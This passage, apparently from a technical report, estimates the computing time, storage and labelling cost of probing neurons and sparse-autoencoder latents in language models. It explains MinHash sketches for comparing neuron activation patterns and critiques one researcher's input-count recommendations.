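Kutomanov recommends about two million inputs as a balance between accuracy and computing resources. Running two million tokens through a fairly large language model takes minutes on one modern chip, so a larger probing set should still be practical. Saving every value, comparing every pair of neurons or paying people to label inputs takes more resources, but researchers can avoid most of that extra use.

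### Running the model

A language model typically uses each of its parameters once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. *PULSE* (2026), a study that uses latents to choose examples for prompts, therefore estimates the cost of a token at about 2P operations for a model with P parameters. For 7 billion parameters and 2 million tokens, that is

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁶) = 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations.

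The chip maker NVIDIA lists a top speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for its Rubin processor in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for language models. At that speed, the calculation takes 7 seconds.

Real experiments run much more slowly than a chip's top speed allows. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that recording transcoder latents from Gemma 2 2B over 24 million tokens took about five hours on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip. The model needs about 5.2 billion operations per token, so running it alone at the A100's top speed would have taken about seven minutes. The whole job took 45 times as long, partly because it included calculating and saving the latents. The following table applies both speeds to the 7-billion-parameter model on a Rubin processor.

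| Tokens | Operations | At top speed | 45 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,585 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 0.01 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 2 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 7 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 100 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 6 minutes | 4 hours |
| 1.5 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 hours | 66 hours |

Computing time is therefore a poor reason to stop at 2,585 inputs if more are available. It starts to matter at around 100 million tokens, or sooner for a much larger model.

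A single layer takes even less computation if a researcher already has the vectors that enter it. Running two million inputs through Kutomanov's layer of 2,048 neurons, each with 512 incoming numbers, takes about 2.1 trillion multiplications and as many additions, which is about a thousandth of a second of work at Rubin's top speed. Kutomanov calls this stage "extremely resource-intensive", which is hard to justify for a layer of this size.

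### Storing activations

Signatures take up little space because each entry is a single bit. For Kutomanov's layer, 2,048 neurons times 2 million inputs is 4.1 billion bits, or 512 MB, which fits easily in a laptop's memory.

Saving the values themselves takes much more storage. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* recorded 98,304 neurons in each copy of GPT2-medium over 100 million tokens. At two bytes per value, that would be about 20 terabytes per copy, enough to fill a hard drive of a size that *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) lists as available since 2021. The GPT2 study gives the total for two models as 36 petabytes, which appears to be a slip for terabytes.

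The researchers avoided the problem by keeping running totals. The correlation between two neurons with values x and y on n tokens is

ρ = (Σxy − n x̄ȳ) / √[(Σx² − n x̄²)(Σy² − n ȳ²)],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A program can add each token's contribution to the sums and then discard the values. The sum Σxy needs one number for every pair of neurons, which comes to 9.7 billion numbers for two copies of GPT2-medium, or about 39 GB at four bytes each. This stays the same whether the program processes a million tokens or a billion.

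To measure activation frequencies, a program needs to store only one count per neuron. To track the strongest responses, it can keep a top-k list for each neuron, which holds the k highest values so far and their token positions. A new value enters the list only if it exceeds the lowest value there. Top-20 lists for 100,000 neurons take about 16 MB, and if the tokens arrive in random order, each list changes only about 330 times in 100 million tokens.

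Top-k lists leave out weaker responses, which can have a different meaning. Reservoir sampling can capture these by keeping a random sample of k activations. Once the sample is full, the i-th activation enters it with probability k/i and replaces a random member, so every activation so far is equally likely to be in the sample. A program can also keep a separate sample for each range of activation values.

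Saving only the non-zero values also works well for rarely active latents. *Circuit Insights* needed about 12 GB per layer for 16,000 latents and 24 million tokens, while saving every value at two bytes each would have taken nearly 800 GB.

With running totals, a new question may require running the model again. Saving every activation makes sense if researchers will reuse them many times, as developers of sparse autoencoders do when they train several versions on one layer. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, used about 19 petabytes of storage for 8 billion tokens. Its developers calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) used about 110 petabytes.

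Academic groups often can't store that much. *Llama Scope* (2024) generated activations during training instead, which avoided needing about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 MB a second. But the developers had to generate the same activations again for each size of autoencoder. All these amounts are for training autoencoders, so they greatly overstate what is needed to describe the finished latents.

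### Describing and labelling

Some of the computing time depends more on the number of units or concepts than on the number of tokens recorded. In *Circuit Insights*, analysing the inputs of 1,000 latents took about 8 hours on the A100, and recording all 24 million tokens took 5. At that rate, analysing the inputs of all 16,384 latents in one layer would take about 131 hours. Analysing how the latents affect the model's output added about 4 hours per 1,000 latents for five possible next tokens and 12 hours for fifteen.

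Human labels cost much more per input. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.004 per judgement. At that rate, three judgements on each of two million inputs would cost $24,000 for a single concept.

### Comparing neurons

Matching two layers of 2,048 neurons requires comparing every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, which makes 4.2 million pairs. A direct comparison of two signatures goes through all two million inputs, so the total is

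2,048² × 2,000,000 ≈ 8.4 × 10¹² operations.

Kutomanov calculates about 8 trillion operations for the pairs within a single layer, but this counts each pair twice. The figure is correct for matching two layers.

This comparison is practical, although Kutomanov considers it impractical. An ordinary processor can compare 64 entries of a signature at once, which reduces the work to about 130 billion steps, or a minute or two on one core. A graphics processor can multiply the two layers' signature matrices to get the number of shared activations for every pair. A program can then calculate all the Jaccard distances from these numbers and each neuron's own activation count. The multiplication takes about four thousandths of a second at Rubin's top speed. A program can also do it in batches, adding up the shared activations as it goes, and needs only 17 MB for the 4.2 million counts.

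Comparing whole models takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. For two copies of GPT2-medium, updating the 9.7 billion sums takes about 19 billion operations per token, around 12 times as many as running both models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes this computation as an obstacle to studying larger models and suggests comparing only adjacent layers, because the most similar neurons tend to be at similar depths. With 24 layers, comparing each layer with its counterpart and that layer's immediate neighbours would cover 70 of the 576 pairs of layers, about an eighth of the work.

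### How a MinHash sketch works

Kutomanov's solution is to shorten the signatures with a MinHash sketch, which replaces each one with K numbers. To get one of these numbers, a program puts the inputs in a random order and finds the rank of the first one that activates the neuron. Kutomanov's example has six inputs.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the random order | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
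| Active | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The active inputs have ranks 3, 2 and 4, so the MinHash value is the lowest of these, 2.

Suppose a second neuron has the signature 0 0 0 1 1 1. Its active inputs have ranks 2, 4 and 5, so its MinHash value is also 2. Inputs 1, 4, 5 and 6 each activate at least one of the two neurons. The two MinHash values agree if the first of these four in the random order activates both neurons. Here the first is input 4, which does activate both. If input 1 or 6 had come first, the values would have differed.

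Each of the four inputs is equally likely to come first, and two of them activate both neurons, so the chance of agreement is 2/4. Andrei Broder proved in 1997 that the chance of agreement always equals the Jaccard index, which is one minus the Jaccard distance.

With K random orders, the share of MinHash values that differ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the Jaccard distance, d. Its standard error is √(d(1 − d)/K), which is largest at d = 0.5. Shuffling millions of inputs hundreds of times would be slow, so programs instead use hash functions, which assign each input a number that looks random.

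Matching neurons requires knowing which of two distances is smaller. The estimates come out in the right order if each misses its true distance by less than half the gap between them. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one estimate strays that far towards the other to e^(−K·gap²/2), and the union bound doubles this for two estimates. If α is the accepted chance of misordering the distances, this gives

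K ≥ 2 ln(2/α) / gap².

For α = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 requires 738 hash functions and a gap of 0.05 requires 2,951. The 738 is also the number of inputs needed to estimate one frequency to within 0.05, because both calculations allow the same error at the same confidence.

This formula covers only one comparison, but matching a whole layer requires all 4.2 million estimates to be accurate enough. Applying the union bound to all of them raises K to about 3,650 for a gap of 0.1, well above the 100 to 1,000 that Kutomanov suggests for signatures with around a million entries.

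With K = 512, a sketch takes about 2 KB per neuron at four bytes per number, compared with 250 KB for a signature of two million entries. Comparing two layers takes about 2 billion steps with sketches, instead of 8.4 trillion with full signatures. But building the sketches takes K steps for every activation, or about a trillion steps for a layer whose neurons are active on half the inputs. That is more than the 130 billion steps needed to compare two layers' full signatures 64 entries at a time.

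Sketches are more useful when researchers compare many networks, because they build each network's sketches only once. Comparing a hundred networks involves 4,950 pairs of layers but only 100 sets of sketches. Sketches are of little use for very rare latents. If a latent is active on 125 of two million inputs, a list of those inputs represents it exactly and is shorter than a sketch of 512 numbers.

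### Matching two small layers

Kutomanov tested the method on the two small networks that learned to recognise an ellipse in a plane. Each had one hidden layer of 32 neurons. After 20 passes through the training data, both classified about 99% of the test points correctly, although the boundaries of their neurons looked quite different.

Kutomanov recorded all the neurons on 16,000 points and built sketches with K = 512. The Hungarian algorithm then paired the neurons of the two networks one-to-one to minimize the total distance between pairs. The layer distance is the average distance over the 32 pairs.

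| | Sketches | Full signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Reported layer distance | 0.1696 | 0.1560 |
| Average of the 32 listed distances | 0.180 | 0.183 |

Across all 1,024 possible pairs, the sketches' estimates differed from the exact distances by an average of 0.0136. The root mean square error was 0.0173, below the theoretical maximum standard error of 0.022 at K = 512.

The reported layer distances are less reliable because they don't match the averages of the distances Kutomanov lists. The listed distances are also more plausible. Errors in separate pairs should partly cancel in the average, so a difference of 0.003 is easier to explain than one of 0.0136. Choosing the pairs with the lowest estimates also tends to make the sketches' average too low, but the reported average is higher than the exact one.

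The matches were fairly stable, with 28 of the 32 unchanged. The other four changed in two swaps, each with two neurons exchanging partners. In one swap, the neurons had no good partner, with distances of about 0.8. In the other, the exact distances of the original pairs total 0.735 and the estimated distances of the pairs chosen using the sketches total 0.748, so the choice was probably close.

The layer distance is hard to judge without a comparison with unrelated layers. Kutomanov interprets it as fairly high similarity, but in two dimensions even random neurons can be paired with similar ones. Suppose each layer had 32 neurons with constants of zero and random directions. The best matching would pair neurons about 20 degrees apart on average, and for inputs spread evenly in all directions, two neurons 20 degrees apart have a Jaccard distance of 0.2. The trained neurons have other constants,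 so this is only a rough baseline, but a distance of 0.17 or 0.18 could be close to what chance would produce.

The experiment supports using sketches to approximate Jaccard distances, but it provides little evidence about how many inputs are needed. Kutomanov didn't vary N or K, and never tested the two-million figure on a layer of the size it was calculated for.

### When more inputs stop helping

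An estimated distance between two neurons has two sources of random error. The probing set contains only a sample of possible inputs, and the sketch uses only K random orders of that sample. If n independent inputs activate at least one of the two neurons, the combined standard error is approximately

√( d(1 − d) × (1/n + 1/K) ).

Adding inputs reduces only the 1/n term. The following table shows the standard error for d = 0.5, the hardest case.

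| Inputs activating at least one neuron | Full signatures | K = 512 | K = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| 2 million | 0.0004 | 0.022 | 0.008 |

With K = 512, increasing the number of activating inputs from 5,000 to 2 million reduces the error only from 0.023 to 0.022. With 5,000 inputs, increasing K to 4,096 cuts the error by more than half. Once a pair has several thousand activating inputs, increasing K or using the full signatures is therefore a better way to improve the distances than adding inputs.

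A pair of rarely active neurons may have only about 100 activating inputs among two million, in which case a larger K would barely help. When tokens come from the same texts, n should be the effective number of activating inputs.

This limit applies only to sketches. The error in an activation frequency keeps shrinking with more inputs, because a program can count activations exactly.

### Dividing a fixed budget

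Suppose a researcher has ten hours on one Rubin processor to study latents in the 7-billion-parameter model. At the slower speed in the first table, that is enough for about 230 million tokens. The researcher could reasonably divide the time as follows.

1. Decide which questions to answer before recording anything, because running totals contain only what the program was set up to count.
2. Run a pilot of about 100,000 tokens from each of two kinds of text. This takes less than a minute and gives the actual speed, rough frequencies for the more active latents, and an estimate of how strongly activations cluster within texts.
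3. Spend about six hours on the main recording, divided equally between the two kinds of text. That gives nearly 70 million tokens of each. If activations come in groups of about seven, a latent active on one token in 100,000 gets the equivalent of almost 100 independent activations from each kind of text.
4. During this recording, count activations and overlaps exactly where memory allows. If sketches are necessary, choose K to suit the required error. A standard error of 0.01 at d = 0.5, for example, takes 5,000 hash functions and 5,000 activating inputs per pair.
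5. Compare the results from two random halves of the texts after each hour. If they already agree closely enough for the latents of interest, stop early and use the time for another kind of text.
6. Use the remaining hours to search for inputs that activate the rarest latents and to test finished labels on new texts. Pay for human labels only at this stage, when the recordings show which inputs would be most informative.
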